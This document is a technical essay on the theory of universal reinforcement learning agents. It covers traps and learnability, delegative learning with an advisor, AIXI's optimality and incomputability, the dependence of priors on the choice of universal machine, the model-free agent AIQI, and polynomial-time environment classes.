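Kosoy wanted a definition of intelligence that explains why intelligence works. No agent can do well in every environment, so the definition has to assume something about the environment. She first suggested that humanity's environment is fairly favourable, because a single person or small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on an untested policy. Human history would then resemble a long series of separate trials, each lasting one lifetime. Billions of years of evolution also produced no gene that destroyed all life.

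Taylor replied that people avoid some disasters by thinking about them in advance, as they did in phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and in avoiding nuclear war. Most species have gone extinct, so the record of life on Earth is hardly reassuring. She preferred specific assumptions, for instance that physical laws are the same everywhere and that the effects of a local action usually stay local and fade. Kosoy answered that governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was visible, so the case is a poor model of a danger that people must handle correctly the first time. The survival of life is also weak evidence for a favourable world, since nobody would be here to notice if life had ended.

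Kosoy then proposed a more careful assumption, that the agent can explore the world in layers. It starts with a cautious policy that has only a small chance of falling into a trap at each step. If that chance is one in a million and the policy runs for 10,000 steps, the total risk is about 1%. After running the policy for a while, the agent has observed enough to follow a more ambitious one safely, and so on. The assumption allows traps as long as the agent learns about each one before reaching it. Taylor had no objection to studying such worlds, but she doubted that the real world is one of them and thought it would be a mistake to consider an algorithm safe because it works in them.

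Kosoy and Taylor disagreed most clearly over the two buttons. Kosoy asked which assumption could rule out one of the two worlds. Taylor proposed keeping both and no longer requiring the agent to do well in each. In Taylor's view, the agent should maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. If the prior gives world X a weight of 0.9, the agent presses A and expects 900 out of 1,000. In world Y it earns nothing, but pressing A was still the best decision given what it knew.

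Kosoy had two objections to stopping there. The first was that good performance on average over a prior does not explain why intelligent agents succeed in the actual world, where agents with some priors would perform terribly. An agent that gives enough weight to the hypothesis that lifting its left arm leads to hell will never lift it, and so will never find out that the hypothesis is false. Taylor thought that evolution could explain the success, because it tries many priors and keeps those that work. Kosoy's second objection was about computation. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, comes close to Bayes-optimality with a feasible amount of computation in some classes without traps, but she suspected, though she had not proved, that no feasible method does so in general.

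Taylor also pointed out a danger in using posterior sampling where traps exist. If an agent assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, it has a 5% chance of starting one each time it samples. If that probability stays at 5%, the chance of war over 20 samples is about 64%. Kosoy expected the agent to discard the hypothesis before acting on it, but offered this as an idea to formalise, not as a result.

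Taylor's position seems right for an agent that has to press a button, because no assumption about learnability determines which button it should press. But this position leaves a theorist much less to prove. Everything then depends on the prior, and the theory no longer explains which priors are good.

### A trap depends on how the hypotheses are divided

Kosoy herself pointed out a difficulty for any attempt to restrict a class to worlds without traps. In a single world Z, a fair coin could decide which button is the good one. Pressing A in Z would then give an agent a 50% chance of 1,000 and a 50% chance of nothing, exactly as it does when the agent assigns equal weights to worlds X and Y.

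The regrets are different. No policy for Z can base its choice on how the coin will land, so every policy earns 500 on average. Every policy therefore has zero regret, and Z contains no trap by definition. In the class of X and Y, regret is measured against a policy that presses the correct button and earns 1,000. Whether there is a trap depends on whether the theorist treats the uncertainty as the agent's ignorance or as chance in the world.

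One could make any class learnable this way by merging all its members into a single random world, whose best policy would have zero regret. But that policy is the Bayes-optimal one for the original class, so the theorem would add nothing to Taylor's proposal. A regret bound is informative only to the extent that the hypotheses differ in ways the agent could have discovered.

Only avoidable losses count as traps. Taylor objected that a ban on traps would exclude any world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since such a world can't return from high entropy to low entropy. Kosoy replied that a trap is, roughly, an action that loses long-term value compared with the best available action. If the universe runs down whatever the agent does, the best policy suffers the same loss and there is no regret. When the agent discounts at a fixed rate, whether an action is a trap becomes a matter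 of degree, because it can lose a large fraction of the value without losing all of it.

### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still allows traps and requires low regret, but gives the agent an advisor, usually imagined as a human. At any step, the agent may hand the choice of action to the advisor and watch what the advisor does. In the two-button problem, the agent lets the advisor make the first press and loses nothing.

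The summary in *[AN #57] Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* concerns worlds with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the long-term value an agent can achieve. The agent learns from an advisor who must never enter a trap and must take the best action at least some of the time. The second condition is needed because an advisor who always waited would be safe but teach the agent nothing. The advisor may otherwise perform poorly, and the agent can end up doing much better than the advisor.

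On the panel with the fuse, a suitable advisor never flips the fused switch. Whenever flipping some switch is the best move, the advisor makes that flip with a probability of at least 1 in 100. Once the agent has seen the advisor flip a switch, it can safely use that switch itself. The agent may have to delegate about 100 steps before it sees a useful flip, so a less competent advisor makes learning slower. The algorithm combines posterior sampling with a rule that delegates the choice to the advisor when an action might be a trap under hypotheses that still have significant probability.

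Kosoy proves that regret is sublinear under these assumptions, so the share of the achievable reward that the agent loses tends to zero as its horizon lengthens. The proof covers finite MDPs with a finite number of hypotheses, and the agent must know its discount rate in advance to set the algorithm's parameters. The result is consistent with the two-button calculation, which requires X and Y to look the same until the agent commits. The advisor makes them look different, as a reliable label on the good button would.

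Relying on an advisor works only if the advisor already knows where the traps are. A child can rely on a parent and an AI system on its operator, but humanity as a whole has no advisor. Kosoy acknowledged in 2018 that the approach may move the difficulty elsewhere, since even knowledge inherited through evolution must have come from somewhere. The agent also has to trust the advisor about long-term consequences it can't safely test.

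Taylor questioned whether a real person would meet the conditions once an AI system had started to change the world. An operator who acts sensibly alone may not do so when asked to take over a half-built nuclear reactor they don't understand. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of the reasoning behind each action. The agent would learn to keep the diary too, and since the advisor would not build a reactor without a written explanation, neither would the agent. Taylor considered this essentially the same as requiring the AI system to be transparent, which is itself a difficult problem. Kosoy accepted the comparison but thought the theory would produce transparency without a separate technique.

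The advisor must also be ready to act at any step, which is unrealistic for a system that makes many decisions per second. Grouping several steps into a single action would demand less of the advisor, but the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of steps in each group, and Kosoy expected the regret bound to worsen exponentially too.

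## What does a theory gain and lose by admitting every computable environment?

A theory that admits every computable environment assumes very little about the world, but it can't promise low regret because some of those environments contain traps. Marcus Hutter proposed this approach in 2000, when he introduced AIXI, an agent that is Bayes-optimal for a particular prior over these environments. Much of the later research is about what else AIXI achieves, and many of the results have been negative.

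### The case for the class

Theorists usually assume that the agent sees the whole state, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike follows Hutter in dropping all three assumptions and requires at most that the environment be computable. On this view, the real world is too complicated for a model with a fixed number of unknown parameters, so it is safer to start with an infinite list of candidate environments and use evidence to choose among them.

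Leike also gives a physical reason to expect the class to contain the true world. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable theories, and a region of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information and change state only a finite number of times per second. This is good evidence that the class is large enough, but it also suggests that it is larger than necessary. If an agent's surroundings have finitely many possible states, they form a finite POMDP, although the table describing it would be too large to write down.

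The class of computable environments is countable, so a prior can give each member a positive weight. It can give more weight to environments with shorter programs, since a shorter program is a simpler hypothesis.

### From programs to a prior

Ray Solomonoff developed this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and Hutter extended it to agents. It starts from a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program. Each program p is a string of bits that reads the agent's actions one at a time and writes a response after each. Write eₜ for the observation and reward at step t taken together. The prior probability of the responses e₁…eₜ, given the actions a₁…aₜ, is

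ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum includes every program p that writes e₁…eₜ when it reads a₁…aₜ. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

Each program is deterministic, but the sum also covers random worlds. A program that prints a particular record of n coin tosses can store the record in about n extra bits, which lowers its weight by a factor of about 2ⁿ. This matches the record's probability under a fair coin, 2^(−n). The same ξ therefore results from averaging over probabilistic environments ν with weights of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν.

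In the switch world with 30 switches and a hidden goal, the candidate programs share the code for the panel and differ in how they specify the goal. Suppose specifying "all on" takes 10 bits and specifying a goal with no pattern takes 30. "All on" then has about a million times the weight of any particular patternless goal. With this prior, the agent has a reason to try simple settings early, which it lacked with equal weights. This doesn't help if the goal has no pattern.

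### Programs that get stuck

Some programs stop responding at some point, and no algorithm can leave them out and still list every environment that always responds. Suppose one could. Then consider an environment that, at step n, computes the response of the n-th environment on the list and gives a different one. This environment is computable and always responds, but it differs from every environment on the list, so the list was incomplete. A numbering of the environments that always respond still exists in principle, but no algorithm can produce it.

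Hutter's mixture therefore includes the programs that get stuck. An algorithm can run all programs side by side and add a program's weight to a running total whenever that program writes the required responses. The total approaches ξ from below, so ξ is semicomputable (in full, lower semicomputable), and the mixture covers every semicomputable environment. Leike shows that if the stuck programs are left out of the version of the prior for sequences, then with certain universal machines no algorithm's estimates even converge to the resulting probabilities.

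The drawback of admitting every computable environment is that ξ's probabilities can add up to less than 1. If programs with 30% of the remaining weight never respond to the next action, the possible responses have a total probability of 0.7. The usual formula for AIXI in effect treats the missing 0.3 as the probability that the world ends and gives no further reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward, for which it is less obvious how to value a history that breaks off. It also considers the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1, and proves that for ordinary rewards this gives the same values as the usual formula.

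### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that plans optimally as if ξ were the true environment. Let W(h) be the most discounted reward it can expect after history h. Then

W(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · (γₜr + W(hae))

where the sum runs over the possible responses e, r is the reward in e, γₜ is the weight of rewards at step t, and hae is the history extended by the action and its response. AIXI takes the action a that achieves the maximum. To calculate ξ(e | h, a), it divides the prior probability of the extended history by that of the history so far, which eliminates every program that the history contradicts.

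The formula has no separate term for exploration. An action that reveals which programs are wrong improves later choices, and W(hae) includes that benefit. For this reason, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as implicitly solving the trade-off between exploring and using existing knowledge.

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction, meaning that no policy has a higher average value under ξ. That guarantee depends entirely on the weights in ξ. We need a different kind of result to learn whether AIXI does well in a particular world.

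### What AIXI learns and where it stops looking

Prediction with Solomonoff's prior works very well. On a deterministic computable sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most about the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Leike proves a similar result for AIXI. In any environment in the class, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. Its estimates for policies it doesn't follow need not converge, so it may underestimate a much better policy and never try it.

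Laurent Orseau showed that this happens. In his world, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1/2, while "explore" leads to a long stretch without reward and then back to the start. The stretch gets longer over time, so an agent that explores at step t keeps only a fraction 1/t of the value. If AIXI explored infinitely often, the value of its policy at those steps would approach zero, and so would its estimate of that value. But the evidence never contradicts this world, so AIXI always gives it at least some positive weight w. Since staying there is worth 1/2, AIXI's estimate of its best option can't fall below w/2. AIXI must therefore eventually stop exploring.

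A second computable world is identical up to that step, but "explore" always gives a reward of 1 after it. AIXI has seen the same history in both worlds, so it keeps staying and receives 1/2 forever when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. AIXI is therefore not asymptotically optimal for the computable environments, even in the weak sense, and no positive weighting of the class avoids the problem.

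### Optimality in the limit

Other agents do better in the limit, but how much better depends on which quantity has to converge. The shortfall at step t is the difference between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to go to zero with probability 1 as t grows. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the running average of the shortfall to go to zero with probability 1. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected shortfall to go to zero.

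Suppose an agent has a shortfall of 1 on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 on all others. Its average shortfall is about 0.011 after 1,024 steps and tends to 0, so it meets the weak standard, but it fails the other two. If the agent instead has a shortfall of 1 at each step t with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps, and 0 otherwise, its expected shortfall tends to 0, so it is optimal in mean. It still fails the strong standard, because with probability 1 it has a shortfall of 1 on infinitely many steps.

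Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that an agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal for some discount functions, including geometric discounting, but only if it is incomputable. Lattimore later combined AIXI with deliberate exploration in an agent called BayesExp. BayesExp explores for a whole effective horizon when the expected information gain about its environment is high enough, and otherwise acts like AIXI for one step. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the time step t.

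That condition matters because in some worlds the agent must repeatedly explore for an entire effective horizon or miss opportunities that appear late. If the horizon at step t is about t steps long, an exploration that starts at step 1,000 lasts until step 2,000, so the agent acts suboptimally for half of its first 2,000 steps. Lattimore proved that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal under discounting that produces such a horizon.

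Leike's theorem on Thompson sampling establishes optimality in mean and doesn't depend on the discounting. The idea is easiest to see in deterministic worlds. If the agent samples an environment that predicts more reward than the true one can give, it receives less than predicted, which counts against that environment. An environment that predicts too little reward may remain plausible while the agent follows the policy that is best for it. But the agent regularly samples the true environment, or one that leads to equally good behaviour, and then receives more reward than the pessimistic environment allowed. Over time, the environments that lead to bad decisions lose their weight. Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent commits to each sampled environment for a while, even after the first step has put it in a bad position.

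No deterministic agent can meet the strong standard across the computable environments. In the earlier example, where staying gives a moderate reward and exploring loses a substantial share of the value, an agent that explores infinitely often has a large shortfall infinitely often. If the agent instead stops exploring at some step, an environment's program can store that step's number and open a better option afterwards, which the agent never tries. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) notes that Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 result excludes deterministic agents even if the shortfall only has to stay below a fixed tolerance, provided that tolerance is under 1/4.

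Randomised agents can avoid this. An agent's value is an average over its future random choices, so a small chance of exploring at each step lowers that value only slightly. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter described a randomised agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

No computable agent meets any of these standards in every world in the class, because the world built to defeat its policy is also computable. In that world, a deterministic policy earns nothing and a randomised policy earns at most about 1/2 per step on average, while another policy earns 1 at every step.

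### No limit on the number of mistakes

No agent can have a useful guarantee about finite periods that holds in every computable world. For any policy, computable or not, that chooses between two actions, we can list the action it is less likely to take after each possible history of up to a million steps. We can then define a world that gives a reward of 1 for the listed action and 0 for the other, and after a million steps gives 1 for every action. The list is enormous but finite, so a program can store it and the world is computable.

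The policy earns at most 1/2 per step on average over the first million steps, while the best policy earns 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, nearly all of these steps count as mistakes. The same construction works for any number of steps. So no agent has a finite sample complexity bound that holds across the whole class, even though some agents eventually do well in each environment.

Leike acknowledges a tension between discounting and asymptotic guarantees. Discounting gives the near future the most weight, but an asymptotic guarantee ignores any finite number of steps, so an agent can be "arbitrarily lazy" for any finite time and still satisfy it. Theorists have to assume more about the environment to get precise bounds.

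### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had other arguments for AIXI that did not rely on limits. One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, including policies that ignore their observations.

No policy σ can beat π in this sense. If the two policies differ, there is some history h after which π is more likely than σ to take a particular action, say "up". Some world produces the observations in h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is "up" and 0 forever otherwise. π gets more expected reward than σ in this world. The world is computable even if π isn't, because it only has to store one finite history.

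This environment is a finite POMDP, so restricting the class to finite POMDPs wouldn't make Pareto optimality informative. The comparison fails because, for almost any peculiarity of behaviour, the class contains an environment that rewards it.

### Priors that keep AIXI from learning

AIXI's remaining merit is Bayes-optimality, which depends on the prior. The prior depends on the length of each program, which is determined by the universal machine U, and there are infinitely many universal machines. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of U can make AIXI perform very badly.

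Their most striking example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built for any computable deterministic policy π. Each environment ν gets a companion that behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The prior moves most of each environment's weight to its companion, leaving a fraction ε on the original. An environment and its companion make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the value of deviating stays at most ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the value it expects from π exceeds ε.

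Suppose a second setting of the switch panel gives a reward of 0.2, the panel starts in that setting, and π always waits. With ε = 0.01, AIXI will wait forever and never look for the goal that gives a reward of 1. Kosoy worried about an agent that never lifts its left arm, and this prior provably produces that kind of behavior. The prior is still formally valid because it gives every environment in the class a positive weight. Leike's example is a prediction task in which π gets only every third bit right, so AIXI with this prior does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

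A second construction, the indifference prior, applies when only the first m steps count. It uses a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with the opening bits of each program before passing them on. All possible opening strings have equal weight, so every sequence of actions looks equally good. All policies are then Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

The harm a bad prior can do is limited. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, threats of later punishment cannot affect its actions, and it succeeds at sequence prediction with any of these priors. A threat works only if the class contains worlds where the punishment is permanent, or if the agent is too short-sighted to wait for a recovery.

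### How incomputable AIXI is

AIXI's policy is not computable, so AIXI can't belong to its own class of environments. If the policy were computable, some computable world would give reward 0 as long as the agent followed AIXI's policy and reward 1 forever after the agent deviated. AIXI would assign that world some weight w, so it would always estimate the value of deviating as at least w. It would also learn that following its policy brings no reward, so it would deviate, which is a contradiction.

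Some incomputable problems are harder than others, and mathematicians rank them in levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. Limit-computable problems are just above the computable ones. An algorithm for such a problem keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but gives no signal that it has settled. Deciding whether a given program will stop is a problem of this kind. The algorithm answers "no" while the program is running and changes the answer to "yes" if it stops.

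Leike proves that a version of AIXI that always comes within some ε of the best value is limit computable. The bound for exact AIXI is one level higher, so an algorithm would need an oracle for which programs halt in order to settle on AIXI's choices. The extra difficulty comes from ties. If the running estimates for two actions are 0.5000 and 0.4999, more computation may show that the values differ, but it can never confirm that they are equal.

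By comparison, if the agent knows which computable environment it is in, a near-optimal policy is computable, because a program can examine every sequence of actions and responses up to the effective horizon. This is impractical, since with 31 actions and a horizon of 459 steps there are 31⁴⁵⁹ action sequences, a number with 685 digits. But it shows that uncertainty over such a broad class of environments is what makes even near-optimal AIXI uncomputable.

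### AIXI as an ideal to approximate

Defenders of the theory accept that nobody can build AIXI and regard it as an ideal that real agents can approach. *From AGI to ASI* calls incomputability "the big crux", but argues that agents can in principle get closer to AIXI's performance with more computation and data. It measures performance by the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average reward across the environments in the class, weighted by the prior.

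One of Leike's theorems supports this reply. Computable policies can score as close to AIXI as one likes, because a policy could store AIXI's choices for the first k steps and, with enough discounting, later steps barely affect the score. The theorem gives no method for obtaining those choices. Leike considers AIXI a description of strong AI that leaves out the computational details, and advises against treating it as a design. In 2016 he noted that neural networks easily outperformed the existing approximations of AIXI.

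The defenders have a harder time saying which AIXI to approximate, because AIXI depends on the choice of universal machine. In sequence prediction this choice matters little. Any universal machine can simulate another with a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can keep it from collecting the data that would correct it.

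The machine behind the dogmatic prior can differ very little from an ordinary one. With ε = 0.01, it can run every program of the ordinary machine with only seven extra bits. Leike proves that for any version of AIXI, there is another that gets almost the lowest possible score under the first one's weights. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can get nearly the highest possible score under some choice of machine.

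A defender could answer that these machines are contrived and that we should use a natural one, but so far nobody has defined "natural" satisfactorily. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive weights for machines from the lengths of the programs they use to simulate each other, but found that the stable distribution this required does not exist. Requiring a short translator to and from some reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the reference machine. The defenders' reply therefore deals with incomputability but leaves the choice of machine open. More computation brings an agent closer to whichever AIXI it is approximating, but the theory doesn't establish whether that AIXI is any good. Leike's conclusion that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence seems right.

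The usual remedy is extra exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard because its hypotheses are so general, but accepts that a bad prior can stop it from becoming optimal and suggests adding something like Thompson sampling. However, exploring more can reduce reward. Suppose an agent has 101 levers and knows that one of them gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other 100 gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent that considers each of the 100 equally likely to be the best pulls the known lever every time, and earns 1 less in total than if it had always pulled the best lever. Thompson sampling tries the unknown levers until it finds the best one, and loses about 50 on average. An agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will also eventually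 fall into any traps in its environment.

### A universal agent without a model of the world

Researchers have recently asked whether an agent needs to consider hypotheses about environments at all. Most practical reinforcement learning algorithms are model-free, meaning they learn how good actions are without predicting what the world will do. Until Kim and Lee's paper, all the agents with optimality proofs for general environments were model-based, like AIXI.

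Their agent, AIQI, uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to estimate the discounted reward it would receive over the next H steps if it took a given action now and then followed its usual policy. It makes this estimate for each available action and nearly always takes the one with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one. The total that follows an action is known only H steps later, so AIQI inserts the totals into its history at intervals of at least H steps, once the necessary rewards have arrived.

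Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can be made strongly asymptotically optimal up to any chosen tolerance, meaning that with probability 1 its shortfall eventually stays at or below that tolerance. This doesn't contradict the negative result for deterministic agents, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. The same proof technique works for a randomised version of Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that models both the world and its own behaviour, and avoids some questionable assumptions in the original argument.

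The theorem applies to any class of environments for which AIQI's predictor has a "grain of truth", meaning that its mixture includes the correct predictor of the rewards AIQI will receive. This requirement is circular because those rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle randomises when a definite answer would contradict itself. The result then holds for all environments that a program with access to the oracle can simulate, including the computable ones. It also covers groups of AIQI agents, each of which eventually responds almost optimally to the others.

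AIQI does worse than AIXI when it has to learn from someone else's behaviour. If any policy can become optimal by learning from a given stream of experience, AIXI can too. AIQI learns how much reward followed each action under the policy that produced the experience. Suppose a clumsy operator always undoes a correct flip of a switch before reaching the goal. The flip then looks worthless to AIQI, although it would have been valuable to a competent agent.

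The proof also doesn't show how long learning takes. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it requires AIQI to act at random on at most one step in 10,000 and to look at least 917 steps ahead. With two actions, the chance that AIQI takes ten particular actions in a row, all contrary to its current preferences, is about 1 in 10⁴³. If the only route to a better reward begins with those ten actions, AIQI will find it eventually, but not within the lifetime of any physical machine.

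## What changes if the world's laws must run in polynomial time?

Requiring the world's laws to run in polynomial time excludes worlds whose next step would take an impractical amount of computation. It still allows worlds in which computing good actions is impractical or even impossible for the agent.

### Why laws might be cheap to run

The case for requiring polynomial time comes from physics. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and updates each cell from its neighbours, so doubling the number of cells about doubles the work per step. If n particles all attract one another, a simulation has to include the forces between about n² pairs. The class of all computable environments also contains worlds in which one second of events would take longer than the age of the universe to calculate, and nothing we observe suggests that we live in one.

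Quantum mechanics complicates the polynomial-time requirement. Describing n two-state particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles. No known algorithm for ordinary computers simulates every such system in polynomial time, and most experts doubt that one exists. A quantum computer could do it, so a theorist can require polynomial time on a quantum computer instead. The resulting class of worlds is at least as large, because a quantum computer can do everything an ordinary one can at similar speed. The difficulties described below therefore remain, although the cryptographic one then needs codes that quantum computers can't break.

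A quantum computer produces an outcome with the right probability but doesn't output the probability itself. Computing the probability of an outcome can be much harder than simulating the process that produces it, even on an ordinary computer. Suppose a hidden mechanism tosses 30 coins and lights a lamp if the results satisfy a complicated logical formula. Simulating this once takes 30 tosses and one check of the formula. The exact probability that the lamp lights is the share of the 2³⁰ possible results that satisfy the formula, and for formulas in general, nobody knows a way to compute it that is much faster than checking every result.

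Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows the same gap for worlds with short descriptions. Given a description in their notation, a computer can quickly draw the next state and calculate the probability of any single transition. But deciding whether a fixed list of actions reaches the goal with more than a given probability is PP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PP. One problem in that class is deciding whether at least half of all possible assignments satisfy a formula. Simulating the world 10,000 times usually gives an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability. But telling a probability of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + 2⁻³⁰ would take roughly 2⁶⁰ runs.

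This matters to a Bayesian agent, which needs the probability of each observation to update its prior, because a simulator doesn't supply that probability. After 100 random bits, a hypothesis will normally give the whole history a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent could run its simulator for a lifetime without reproducing that history once.

### Where to put the limit

Theorists have put the time limit in different places, and the resulting classes differ.

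The definition requires the transition rule to run in time polynomial in the length of the state, but it doesn't limit how fast the state may grow. A rule that doubles the state by copying it takes little time to run, yet after 40 steps it turns one bit into about a trillion, and the rule may then take time polynomial in a trillion. The judge of n-by-n chess positions was excluded because it had to give its verdict immediately, but it would be allowed if the state could double many times first. An n-by-n board has at most 13 to the power n² arrangements of pieces, so after about 4n² doublings the state is long enough for exhaustive search to count as polynomial. A sensible limit should therefore also restrict growth, for instance to a fixed number of new bits per step. Physics seems to impose a similar restriction, because nothing travels faster than light and so the region an agent can affect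 grows no faster than the cube of the time.

A theorist can instead require that the probability of the next observation be computable in time polynomial in the length of the history. Every world that meets this history-based limit also meets the state-based one, because the history can serve as the state. The reverse fails for worlds with rapidly growing states, and probably for worlds with hidden chance events. For example, the lamp is easy to simulate from its hidden state, but an observer who sees only the formula has to solve the counting problem to predict it. If the world is deterministic apart from the agent's actions and its state grows slowly, the two limits are equivalent, because a computer can replay the history from the beginning.

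The third approach excludes no computable world and gives slow ones less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior, the speed prior, in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own, which gives a string x of bits the weight

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (time p takes to write x)

where the sum includes every program p that writes x. Compare a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps with a 25-bit program that needs 10. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 32 times the weight of the longer one. Under S, the longer program has about three times the weight of the shorter, because it is 100 times as fast. Schmidhuber's original is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to counting the length twice, and there the shorter program wins again by a factor of about ten. Under S, all the strings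 that no program can write within a million steps share at most one millionth of the total weight.

Filan and colleagues prove that if a program generates a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on either of these priors makes a number of errors that grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. Their result for random sequences covers only their own variant. If a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the sequence's probabilities up to a constant factor, the predictor's total loss over n bits exceeds that of a predictor using the true probabilities by at most the order of √(n log n).

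But no polynomial-time algorithm can predict with either prior. If one could, Legg's sequence, which is built to make the predictor wrong at every step, would also take only polynomial time to write, and the theorem would then allow only logarithmically many errors on it. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2ⁿ), for the variant.

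Fixing the polynomial in advance avoids this contradiction. Filan and colleagues describe a predictor, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that runs in polynomial time. It succeeds on every sequence whose probabilities a program can calculate within a chosen polynomial limit while reading only a logarithmic number of its own bits. But it may fail on a sequence that needs a slightly larger polynomial, and the theory gives no basis for choosing the polynomial.

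All of these results are about prediction. Hutter's AIXItl, the best-known attempt to give a universal agent a time limit, limits the agent's candidate policies instead of the environment's laws. It considers every program of up to l bits that, within t steps, proposes an action and estimates the reward it will collect. It keeps a program only if it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that the program never overestimates its reward. Before each action, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. The agent is computable, but after the initial search for proofs, each action still takes about t × 2^l steps, or about 10³³ when l = 100 and t = 1,000.

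### Cheap steps and an uncomputable best policy

If the state can grow without limit, even a simple and fast rule can carry out any computation. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define a process whose state consists of finitely many symbols spread over an unlimited set of positions, with a transition rule that runs in time polynomial in the number of symbols. They prove that every Turing machine is such a process, including a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The state records the tape, the position of the head and the current line of the instruction table, and the transition rule looks up one instruction and carries it out.

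Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. If 1,000 cells are on, only those cells and their neighbours can be on at the next step, so a computer has to examine at most 9,000 cells. Yet with a suitable starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation.

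So a world can be cheap to run at every step while its long-run behaviour answers questions that no algorithm can answer. Consider the following world:

```
write a program p by tossing coins, and show it to the agent
read bet               (1 = p will stop, 0 = p will run forever)
repeat forever:
    run p for one more step, unless it has stopped
    status = 1 if p has stopped, otherwise 0
    reward = 1 if status equals bet, otherwise 0
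    output reward
```

The coins also determine when the program is complete, so every finite program has some chance of appearing. After the bet, each step of the world carries out one instruction and makes one comparison. The world even meets the history-based limit, because running p for t steps is enough to compute the t-th reward.

Suppose program p stops after a million steps. An agent that bet on "forever" earns 1 per step for the first million steps and nothing afterwards, so its average reward tends to 0. An agent that bet on "stop" has an average that tends to 1. To get the best long-run average, an agent must bet correctly on every program it might see. A policy that did so would solve the halting problem, so no computable policy can. An agent can therefore know the complete description of the world, with nothing left to learn, and still have no way to calculate the best action.

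The result depends on how the agent weights later rewards. With γ = 0.99, betting on "stop" is better only if p stops within about 69 steps, which the agent can check by running p. A small change makes the exactly optimal policy uncomputable under this discounting too. Suppose the agent instead bets on whether p will eventually stop with output 0 or output 1, and receives a reward of 1 per step once p has stopped with the output it bet on. If a computable policy always made the better bet, one could write a program that computes the policy's bet on the program itself and outputs the other digit, so the policy would be wrong about it. A policy within a small tolerance of the best is still computable, but this is true for any known computable environment, so requiring the world's laws to run in polynomial time doesn't help here.

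### Planning from a short description

If the state has a fixed length of n bits, the agent can always find the best policy by writing out the table of all 2ⁿ states and working through it. The remaining question is how long planning takes. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives an example with ten coins and ten actions, where each action tosses one of the coins. One sentence describes this world completely but, as with the switch panel, the table is far longer. It lists 10 × 2²⁰ transition probabilities, or about ten million.

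If a world is given as a table, a computer can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the table's size. This holds for the standard cases treated in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987): finite horizon, discounted reward and long-run average reward. A polynomial-time method is little help, though, if the table is exponentially longer than the description the agent started with.

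The results for short descriptions use two complexity classes. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. EXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. Almost all computer scientists believe the same is true of PSPACE-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

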